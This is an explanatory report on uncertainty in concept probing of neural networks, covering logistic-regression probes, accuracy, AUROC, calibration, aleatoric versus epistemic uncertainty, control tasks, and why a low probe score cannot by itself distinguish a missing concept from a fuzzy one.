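# Uncertainty in concept probing: why probes usually report only accuracy, and what accuracy leaves undecided

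## What is a concept probe, and what does it report?

A concept probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether the network represents a given concept. The concept can be anything a person can label, such as past tense in a sentence, a dog in a photograph, or the falsehood of a statement. Training the probe doesn't change the network. The activations are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and a probe is an easy way to get some meaning out of them. If a simple classifier can identify past-tense sentences from these numbers alone, the numbers contain information about tense.

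In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two studies from 2015, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (a fixed list of numbers for each word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the same idea for image models at about the same time. Researchers usually report a single score, such as the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. A score may be poor because the concept is missing from the network, because people themselves disagree about the concept, or because the probe had too few examples or too simple a form. Researchers use measures of uncertainty to try to distinguish these causes.

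### One probe from start to finish

For example, to probe a language model for the concept "fruit" in the botanical sense, a researcher first collects words and labels each one 1 (fruit) or 0 (not fruit). The botanical definition settles unclear cases, so "avocado" gets a 1 and "rhubarb", which is a stalk, gets a 0. The list does not need to be huge. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) probed language models for a different concept and got robust results from 160 examples. Using 2,560 examples worked as well as using the full set of 48,540.

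The researcher then runs every word through the model and saves the activations at one layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector of activations for every token. Probes often read the vector at the last token because it can draw on all the text before it. Researchers choose the layer by trial. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes on early layers did poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle of the stack. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on a development set, which is a set of labelled examples kept apart from the final test. Picking the best of several dozen layers on the test examples would inflate the score.

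The saved vector is the representation, a. In current language models it typically holds several thousand numbers. The usual probe is logistic regression:

p(y=1|a) = 1/(1+exp(−(w·a+b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in a. The product w·a multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b shifts the total up or down. After the shift, a total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

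Fitting means finding w and b. The procedure can start with all weights at zero, so that every word gets 0.5, and then correct them a little at a time. Each example moves w by a small multiple of (y−p)a. An apple with a current probability of 0.3 pulls w towards the apple's representation with a force of 0.7, while a potato at 0.3 pushes w away from the potato's representation with a force of 0.3. After many passes w points, roughly, from the non-fruits to the fruits. (Concept activation vectors, a well-known family of methods, work with this direction.)

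The last step is to test the probe on words that were not used to fit it. This is necessary because a probe with several thousand weights and a few hundred training words can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they have been shuffled at random. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains its probes on 90% of a set of school science questions and tests them on the other 10%. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter split in one experiment, dividing its data by passage so that examples built on the same passage don't appear in both the training and test sets.

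Belinkov writes the resulting score as a function of the probe, the probed model, the probe's dataset and the model's training data. Changing any of them may change the score, so the score isn't a fact about the model alone, even when a paper presents it as one.

### Ten predictions from two probes

The table gives invented results for two probes on ten held-out words.

| Word | Fruit? | Probe A | Probe B |
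|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| cherry | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| mango | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| plum | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| rhubarb | 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| avocado | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| carrot | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| celery | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| potato | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| spinach | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

*Accuracy* is the share of words that a probe puts on the correct side of a threshold, normally 0.5. Both probes get rhubarb and avocado wrong and the rest right, so both score 80%. Guessing "fruit" every time would score 50% here. On a list of ten fruits and ninety vegetables, guessing "not fruit" every time would score 90%, so an accuracy figure means little unless the share of the more common label is also given.

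*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Five fruits and five non-fruits make 25 pairs. The fruit scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8, and scores lower in one, avocado against rhubarb, so the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80, for both probes. Adding 1.5 to Probe A's b raises every word above 0.5 and lowers accuracy to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the order of the scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report AUROC because their score is a position along a direction, with no threshold, and by default is not a probability.

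*Cross-entropy*, also known as log-loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label, averaged over all words. Lower is better. Probe A scores 0.22 on each word it labels correctly and 1.61 on each mistake, for an average of 0.50. Probe B scores 0.01 on each correct label and 4.61 on each mistake, for an average of 0.93. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) classes log-loss as a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

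*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A classifier f is perfectly calibrated if P(Y=+ | f(X)=s) = s for every score s, meaning that a share s of the inputs it scores s are positive. Probe A gives five words a score of 0.80, and four of them are fruits. It gives the other five 0.20, and one of them is a fruit, so Probe A is perfectly calibrated on this list. Probe B gives the same two groups 0.99 and 0.01, so it is off by 0.19 in each. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which is 0 for Probe A and 0.19 for Probe B.

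The probes tie on accuracy and AUROC, but one is badly overconfident. AUROC can also be a poor guide to calibration in real probes. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal as probe inputs and found one that was relatively well calibrated despite a lower AUROC.

Ten words are too few to establish calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. That is a rate of 53%, above the forecast range, but with only 15 cases chance could easily produce the gap. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins, often ten, and compare the average score in each bin with the observed frequency.

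Probe B is Probe A with w and b multiplied by about 3.3. This makes w longer and the probabilities more extreme, but it doesn't change the direction of w, the order of the words, or which side of 0.5 each word falls on. If some w separates the training examples perfectly, lengthening it always lowers the training cross-entropy, so the fit would lengthen it forever if a penalty on large weights or an early stop didn't prevent this. A probability of 0.99 from an ordinary probe therefore depends partly on the training settings. More data may not fully solve the problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites a result that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

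This kind of overconfidence can at least be fixed. Silva Filho and colleagues split log-loss into a calibration part and a refinement part, which are 0.43 and 0.50 of Probe B's 0.93. Replacing every score of 0.99 with 0.80 and every 0.01 with 0.20 removes the calibration part. The refinement part remains because both probes give rhubarb the same score as apples, and no remapping of the scores can separate them.

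### Entropy, posteriors and two kinds of uncertainty

The leftover 0.50 is an *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it equals −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). This gives 0.69 for a fair coin, the highest possible value, 0.50 for an 80/20 split, and zero for a coin with two heads.

A *posterior distribution* is the spread of belief over possible explanations after seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an explanation h given data D is proportional to p(h)·p(D|h), the probability of h before seeing the data times the probability of the data if h is true. Suppose someone takes the same bus ten times and it is late five times. If every rate of lateness seemed equally likely at the start, the posterior now centres on one half with a standard deviation of 0.14, and a true rate of one in three is still quite possible.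 After 1,000 rides and 500 late buses, the standard deviation is 0.016. But the probability that the next bus is late is one half in both cases, so the entropy of that prediction is also the same, 0.69 nats.

The two halves reflect different kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. The toss of a fair coin involves *aleatoric uncertainty* because the outcome varies, and studying the coin for longer does not help predict it. Whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is a matter of *epistemic uncertainty*. A person who knows no Swahili may also put the odds at fifty-fifty, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

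For a probe, the competing explanations are the possible values of w and b. A posterior over them would give every input a range of probabilities, which is wider the less the training examples constrain the answer. Standard logistic regression keeps only the best-fitting pair, so it gives each input a single probability. A probability of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the training examples support a value close to 0.5 or that they barely constrain the value.

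Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that aleatoric uncertainty depends on the features in use, because two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. A probe's only input is the representation at its layer. If the model computes nearly the same vector for rhubarb as for plum, the probe's uncertainty about rhubarb is aleatoric, even though botanists have no doubt about how to classify it.

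More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks define it as the kind that more data reduces. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. Uncertainty about the second region stays at 0.69 no matter how many examples from the first are added, but a single example from the second removes it. Similarly, a fruit probe trained only on supermarket produce may learn more from one acorn than from another thousand apples.

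### Three questions under one name

Papers on probing use "uncertainty" for at least three different things, and much confusion follows from running them together.

One kind of uncertainty is how sure the probed model is of its own answer. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, train a single linear layer on a language model's hidden state to predict whether the model's answer to a question is correct. An output of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the model gets this question right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues look for much the same thing before the model starts answering. In effect, the concept is "this model will get this right", and the labels come from marking the model's answers. The procedure is the one described above, so these probes are easy to mistake for a solution to the problem of uncertainty in probing. But the output doesn't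 show how far to trust the probe, because a 0.6 could rest on a thousand similar questions or on none.

A separate question is how certain the probe's prediction is for a particular input. This question concerns the posterior over w and b, and it arises for every concept, including fruit and correctness.

This report is about how confident a probe is and how sure a researcher can be that the model represents the concept. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, designed a probe to measure both what a model represents and how confident the probe is about it. The report covers a language model's confidence in its own answers only where research on that topic bears on these two questions.

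A probe can give near-certain answers about single inputs while the researcher remains uncertain about the model, and the reverse can also happen. Probe B gives every word a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, but its score of eight correct out of ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Suppose a calibrated probe instead gives every word a probability of about 0.6 or 0.4, and is tested on 10,000 words, half of them fruits. It is right about 60% of the time, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Its output for any one word is nearly worthless, but the researcher can be practically certain that the representation carries some information about fruit.

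## Can accuracy show whether a concept is missing or only fuzzy?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a concept is missing or only fuzzy. A probe may score 80% because the model has lost part of the concept, or because people disagree about the concept, even if the model has lost none of it. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with an example about olives, but their example concerns the probability a probe gives to a single input, so it needs some extension before it applies to accuracy.

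### The olive and the "blicket"

If a classifier trained to detect a concept returns a probability of about 0.5 across a range of examples, researchers commonly conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept. That output isn't enough to support the conclusion, because Wang and colleagues describe two other things that can produce it.

Fruit is a fuzzy concept. Only about 60% of people call an olive a fruit, compared with 72% for an avocado, 53% for a pumpkin and 40% for an acorn. People know what an olive is and what fruit is, but whether an olive is a fruit is still unsettled. A probe that gave the olive a 0.6 probability of being a fruit would therefore be correct.

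The other source of uncertainty is a lack of examples. Suppose someone points to an olive in a martini glass and calls it a "blicket". The word might mean "olive", or it might apply only to cocktails. After this one example, a person might be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket. The word may still have a sharp meaning, and a few more examples could settle the matter. Studying more olives would not settle whether an olive is a fruit, because that uncertainty comes from the fuzzy boundary of "fruit".

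A probability of 0.6 can therefore reflect thorough knowledge of the concept or almost none, and an ordinary classifier returns only the probability. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a probe trained on two examples that have nearly the same representation but opposite labels. Most classifiers that fit these examples give a probability near 0.5 for a new input close to both. The examples provide no information about an input far from both. If labels are assumed to be usually clear-cut, about half of the classifiers that fit the examples give that input a probability near 0 and half give one near 1. The average is 0.5 for both inputs.

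There is good evidence for the human half of the argument. The olive figure comes from *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), in which 30 college students judged 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* puts the sessions two weeks apart. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. On intermediate items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. These changes of mind make it less likely that each student simply had a different sharp definition. The answers weren't random either. Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" largely follows how typical the item is of its category. The percentages are rough, though, because with 30 students an observed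 60% is compatible with a true share from about 42% to 75%.

The 60% figure for blicket is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues tested both concepts with their own probe, which returns a confidence measure along with a probability. It gave the olive a 57% chance of being a fruit and the olive on the tree a 91% chance of being a blicket. The confidence measure, where higher means more knowledge, was 2.3 for fruit and 0.49 for blicket. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the two probabilities could be equal, but this pair of concepts doesn't demonstrate it.

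### From one probability to an accuracy score

Fuzziness also limits accuracy. If a share p of people apply a concept to an input, and the test label comes from one person chosen at random, no classifier can match that label with a probability above the larger of p and 1−p. The average of these limits over the test set is the highest expected accuracy any probe can reach. If people split 60/40 on every item, the best possible probe has an expected accuracy of 60%.

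How the researcher labels the test set also affects the score, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates. They used synthetic images of coloured shapes and concepts such as "warm colour". Before training the probe, they randomly relabelled three-quarters of the positive examples as negative. They then scored the probe against the original labels. Its accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, but its AUROC was almost 1. The probe had learned that a positive image has roughly a one-in-four chance of a positive label. This was correct for the training labels but below the 0.5 threshold, so the probe got nearly all the negatives right and most of the positives wrong. Its AUROC was high because it still almost always scored positives above negatives.

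Another method in the same experiment, an ensemble of linear probes each trained on a random resample of the data, had higher accuracy only because it gave some positive images probabilities above 50%, when the correct probability was 25%. Someone choosing between the methods by accuracy would have picked the one with the worse probabilities.

AUROC was high here because the original labels were clean. If the test labels come from people who disagree, AUROC has a ceiling, as accuracy does. Probe A in the earlier table, with its 80/20 groups, had an AUROC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%.

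### Four explanations of a low score

A low score has at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What is going on | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | The representation doesn't keep positive and negative inputs apart | Another layer or another model |
| Fuzzy concept | People disagree about the labels | No change to the probe or the model |
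| Too few examples | The training examples leave the probe's weights uncertain, or the test is too short | More labelled examples |
| Not linearly readable | The information is there, but no flat boundary separates the labels | A more flexible probe |

Wang and colleagues provide a plausible case of a missing concept. They trained one small image network only to tell colours apart, and linear probes on it did poorly at shape and size. But probes for colour scored high on another network trained only on shape and size, probably because it needed colour to separate the object from the background. A network's training task is therefore an unreliable guide to what it represents. The poor scores for shape don't prove that shape was missing either, because a linear probe would also fail if the network encoded shape nonlinearly.

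A linear probe can score poorly on a concept that is entirely present. Suppose a language model stores the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural) along one direction and the number of its verb along another. Together they determine whether subject and verb agree. But the agreeing sentences sit at two opposite corners of a square and the others sit at the remaining two, so no straight line separates them. If each agreeing corner holds 30% of the sentences and each of the others holds 20%, the best line misclassifies one 20% corner and scores 80%. Logistic regression doesn't find that line. Its best fit gives every sentence a 0.6 probability of agreement, the same figure as for the olive, even though the labels here are perfectly clear and more examples wouldn't help. A probe that can also use the product of the two stored values scores 100%.

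A score of 80% can also come from a short test. Probe B got 8 of 10 answers right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from chance to nearly perfect. If a probe got 800 of 1,000 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be only 77% to 82%.

A large test set doesn't make up for a small training set. A probe trained on ten words may have found a poor direction, and testing it on 1,000 words only measures that direction's accuracy more precisely. The usual check is to train again with more examples and see whether the score rises. Some concepts need very few examples, such as the colour concepts, for which Wang and colleagues' probes needed only about ten labelled images.

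### Two models behind the same 80%

More examples don't help to separate a missing concept from a fuzzy one. Two invented studies of the fruit probe show why.

In the *merged case*, the researcher uses the botanical definition of fruit, so each word has one correct label. But the model computes only 1,000 different vectors for 5,000 words, with five words sharing each vector. Four of the five words are fruits at half of the vectors, and only one is a fruit at the other half. The best a probe can do is predict the majority label at each vector, which gives an accuracy of 80%.

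In the *divided case*, the researcher uses the everyday sense of "fruit" and asks one person about each of 1,000 words. The model gives each word its own vector. For half of the words, 80% of people would say yes, and for the other half, 20% would. The best probe again predicts the majority answer for each word and again scores 80%.

The difference between the studies is in how much the model has lost. Let x be the input, a the representation and y the label. H(y|a) is the entropy of the label that remains, on average, for someone who knows a, and H(y|x) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows x. The *conditional mutual information* I(y;x|a) is how much the entropy drops further when someone who already knows a also learns x:

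I(y;x|a) = H(y|a) − H(y|x,a)

The model computes a from x by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows x can work out a. Knowing both is no better than knowing x alone, which means that H(y|x,a) = H(y|x). Substituting this gives

H(y|a) − H(y|x) = I(y;x|a)

The right-hand side is the information about the label that the input contained but the representation lost. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits (the 0.50 nats from the previous section), compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

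| Bits per word | Merged case | Divided case |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label with no information | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy left after learning the representation | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Entropy left after learning the word itself | 0 | 0.72 |
| Information lost by the representation | 0.72 | 0 |

A perfect probe finds 0.28 bits of information about the label in either study. This is all the information the words contain about the label in the divided case, but little more than a quarter of it in the merged case. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, call a representation *sufficient* for a label when I(y;x|a) is zero. A predictor given a sufficient representation can do at least as well as one given the original input. The representation is sufficient in the divided case but far from sufficient in the merged case.

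The same problem affects log-loss and other proper scoring rules. Recalibration can't remove the refinement part of the score, which can have two sources. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) separates the *grouping loss*, which comes from giving the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ, from the *irreducible loss*, which comes from labels that vary even for a fixed input. For a perfectly calibrated probe, the 0.72 bits are all grouping loss in the merged case and all irreducible loss in the divided case. The paper makes the same point with the Brier score, the mean squared distance between probabilities and labels. A classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

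### Why no probe can tell them apart

A probe is trained and tested only on pairs of a representation and a label. In both studies, each of the 1,000 vectors is equally likely to be drawn, and the label is "fruit" with probability 0.8 for half of the vectors and 0.2 for the other half. The joint distribution of representation and label is therefore the same in both studies. Replacing 1,000 with a number so large that no vector turns up twice in the sample ensures that each word gets only one label.

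A probe takes in such pairs and returns an output, such as an accuracy, a posterior distribution or a verdict. Since each possible dataset is as likely in one study as in the other, so is each possible output. A probe that returns "fuzzy" 90% of the time in the divided case also returns "fuzzy" 90% of the time in the merged case, where that answer is wrong. This also holds for a Bayesian probe, whose prior may favour one explanation but will favour the same one in both studies.

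Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, reach the same result for X-ray scans. In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans with this prediction may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. With one label per scan, the labels split 50/50 in both situations, so there is "no hope of telling them apart". A second, independent label for each scan separates the two situations, because doctors would disagree only about ambiguous scans.

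Some methods train a model to predict two labels for each input and use the covariance between them to measure what the model is missing. The second label can't be a copy of the first. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove that with a copied label the covariance equals the total uncertainty, which combines what the model is missing with the randomness in the labels.

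The researcher has the words as well as the vectors, but this does not in general show whether a concept is missing or only fuzzy. If each word appears once with one label, the data always fit a sharp rule that assigns each word the label it received. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) assumes that labels are deterministic, on the grounds that most datasets contain each example only once.

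*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves how serious the limit is for confidence intervals on the probability of a label given an input. If the intervals must be valid whatever the true distribution is, and no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, they have a minimum average length that doesn't depend on the sample size. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 for every input, the interval must often include 0 and 1, even with a million examples. Narrower intervals require an assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar probabilities. This assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail in the merged case, because the model may treat words as similar when their labels differ.

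Ahdritz and colleagues call uncertainty about ambiguous scans aleatoric and uncertainty about scans the model confuses epistemic, because a better model could remove the confusion. But a probe can't replace the model it is probing, so for the probe the uncertainty is aleatoric in both the merged and the divided case, as it was for rhubarb and plum.

Wang and colleagues say their aleatoric measure shows how fuzzy concepts are "to the model", which could mean either that people's labels are fuzzy or that the network merges inputs with clear labels. In their main test, they created fuzziness by flipping labels at random, using a network that had trained on the colours in question. The probe estimated the resulting label probabilities well. But the test didn't include a network that merges clearly labelled inputs, so it doesn't show that the measure can distinguish fuzzy labels from merging by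 the network.

Another of their examples depends on the opposite reading. Using representations from CoCa, an image-text model, they gave their probe one rabbit picture as a positive example and one dog picture as a negative example. The probe gave a new rabbit picture a probability of 0.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that CoCa puts rabbits and dogs close together. That conclusion is sensible only because everyone already knows that people can tell rabbits from dogs.

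### How much do real models lose?

The merged case assumes that a model gives several inputs exactly the same vector, which current language models almost never do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one. The proof covers random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, in which no two prompts had the same vector. Exceptions require something like rounding the numbers in the model, non-smooth activation functions or deliberately chosen weights.

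Taken literally, this means that I(y;x|a) is zero for the last-token vector of such a model, whatever the concept. The vector identifies the whole prompt, so it contains information about every property of the prompt, and no concept is ever missing. But a probe may not be able to use this information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct prompts from a model's vectors, notes that a single correct answer exists and that the difficulty is computing it. If fruits and vegetables are mixed in a small region with no simple pattern, a probe could memorise the ones in its training data, but this wouldn't help it with new words.

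For language models, then, "missing" has to mean that a reasonable probe, given a reasonable number of examples, couldn't learn to separate the two labels using the representation. The difference between a missing concept and an unreadable one is therefore a matter of degree. It is still hard to tell either from a fuzzy concept. When every vector is different, the probe only has a region in which 80% of the labels are positive. The exceptions may follow an intricate rule or no rule at all, and Barber's theorem applies to the vectors just as it does to the words.

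### What a measure of uncertainty can separate

A measure of the probe's uncertainty does help with the olive and the blicket. Suppose 80% of the examples with nearly the same representation are positive. As with the late buses, the posterior is wide after ten examples and narrow after 1,000. The estimate is close to 0.8 either way, but only the larger sample shows that the labels really are mixed at about 80/20. A probe that reports its posterior shows this difference, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

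This works only if the probe's assumptions are roughly right. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained several methods on a large sample in which the probability of a positive label varied rapidly in one region. An ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier (a Bayesian method that Wang and colleagues' probe also builds on) both gave a wrong answer there with high confidence. Similarly, a Bayesian linear probe for subject-verb agreement, given enough sentences, would become almost certain that each one has a 0.6 chance of agreeing. Comparing it with a more flexible probe would expose the mistake.

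When adding examples and using more flexible probes no longer improves the score, finding out whether the concept is missing or fuzzy requires data that the probe doesn't have. The direct method is to collect several labels for each input. Establishing the true level of aleatoric uncertainty likewise requires repeated measurements or several annotators, according to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

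When each input has only one label, a researcher can sometimes show that a concept is less fuzzy than the probe makes it look by training a separate classifier on the text itself. If the classifier predicts new labels with 95% accuracy, people can't be splitting 80/20 on most words, so the probe's 80% accuracy must be due to the representation or the probe. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a more systematic method, dividing the inputs that received the same score into regions and comparing the share of positives in each. If a fruit probe scores a group of foods at 0.8, but 60% of the savoury ones and 100% of the sweet ones are fruits, the probe has failed to use a real difference between them. The comparison gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, and they found such losses in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data unlike the training data. Finding no such difference doesn't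 show that the concept is fuzzy, because the labels may follow a rule that nobody has tried.

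## Why do most probing studies report accuracy and little else?

The best-documented reason for reporting mainly accuracy is that researchers first used probes to compare layers and models, which requires only one number for each. Other reasons are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them because papers rarely explain why they leave a measure out. The habit has weakened, and several probing papers from 2025 and 2026 report AUROC, error bars and sometimes calibration. But their error bars describe the overall score, not the probe's predictions for single inputs.

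### Comparing layers

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes at many layers of an image classifier and had each probe predict the same classes as the classifier. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they measured. It rose only once between them, by one percentage point.

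A layer can't contain more information about the label than the layer before it, so the later layers only made the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio needed only the order of the errors to show this. They also had little reason to ask whether a concept was missing, because they probed for the classes that the network had learned to recognise.

They trained their probes with cross-entropy to output probabilities, but for many experiments they reported the error rate, "since this is ultimately often the quantity that matters the most". That is a sensible reason if the goal is a good image classifier, but a weaker one if the goal is to find out what a network represents, because the error rate is the same whether a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

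### From a comparison to a verdict

Language researchers soon used the same kind of score to decide whether a model represented a property at all, and Belinkov collects examples. Conneau and colleagues (2018) wrote that if a classifier can predict tense, the model is storing readable information about tense. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues (2017) were more careful and allowed that the model might encode the property in a form that isn't useful.

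An accuracy score can be good enough for comparing two layers but not for judging how well one layer represents a concept. Suppose probes on two layers get 90% and 80% of test words right, and someone then flips a random fifth of the yes-or-no test labels. The scores drop to 74% and 68%. The first layer still scores higher, but a researcher who saw only the 68% might decide that the second layer barely represents the concept. Belinkov concluded in 2021 that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are difficult to make, while better controls and metrics do allow relative ones.

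Some early studies did report how uncertain their scores were. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed four kinds of language model on eight linguistic tasks. They scored every probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Their 95% intervals were within half a point on most tasks. On a small set of difficult pronoun problems, the intervals were about ±3 points, or ±6 for BERT-large, the largest model. BERT-large's biggest gain over ELMo, an earlier two-layer model, was 7.8 points on these problems. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.7 points (the square root of 3² + 6²), so even this gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

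### A different complaint about accuracy

Between 2018 and 2021, critics of accuracy worried mainly that high scores could be misleading. A strong probe with plenty of training data can learn a task by itself, so it can score well even if the representation contributes little. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this that researchers still use.

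Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it would then be a preposition in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

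selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy, but the network with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

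Selectivity is still a single score. It doesn't show which predictions are confident or whether the labels are fuzzy, and it can even be higher for the worse representation. In the merged case from the previous section, five words shared each vector. In the divided case, every word had its own vector but people disagreed about the labels. Suppose every word appears many times in both the training and the test data, a new person labels each occurrence in the divided case, and the probe can memorise one answer per vector. The probe scores 80% on the real task in both cases. If the control task assigns each word one of two labels by coin flip, the probe scores 100% on it in the divided case. In the merged case it can only give the majority label among the five words at each vector, which is right 69% of the time on average. Selectivity is therefore −20 points in the divided case and +11 in the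 merged case, although only the merged representation has lost information about the concept.

Hewitt and Liang's results tables have no error bars. Two of the tables include the same probe for grammatical dependencies (which word each word depends on), with default settings and on the same layer, but its accuracy is 89.0% in one and 89.7% in the other. The most likely explanation is that they trained it twice. If so, retraining moved this score by 0.7 points, more than the 0.6 points that separate ELMo's two layers on part-of-speech tagging.

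Later critics questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that presents the task to the language model as a prompt. The method got 74% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

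Other critics proposed replacing accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), for example, used the length of the code needed to transmit the labels. But the debate was still about how much of a high score was due to the probe. Belinkov's closing advice covers baselines, controls, the complexity of the probe and interventions on the model, but not measures of the probe's uncertainty. The focus on overly powerful probes probably drew attention away from what a low score means.

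Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a remedy for misleadingly high accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses them to interpret its own probes' accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to AUROC. Its probes predict which steps in a model's reasoning have a certain property, and success is more common at early steps. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same step, so that a probe can't outscore the control just by detecting the step. The real probes' AUROC is higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another.

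### Why accuracy was convenient

Large test sets make random error look negligible. Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on a standard collection of about 40,000 words of news text. At 97% accuracy, the usual formula √(p(1−p)/n) gives a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points. But the formula treats the words as independent, even though words in the same sentence are related, and it leaves out uncertainty from the probe's training.

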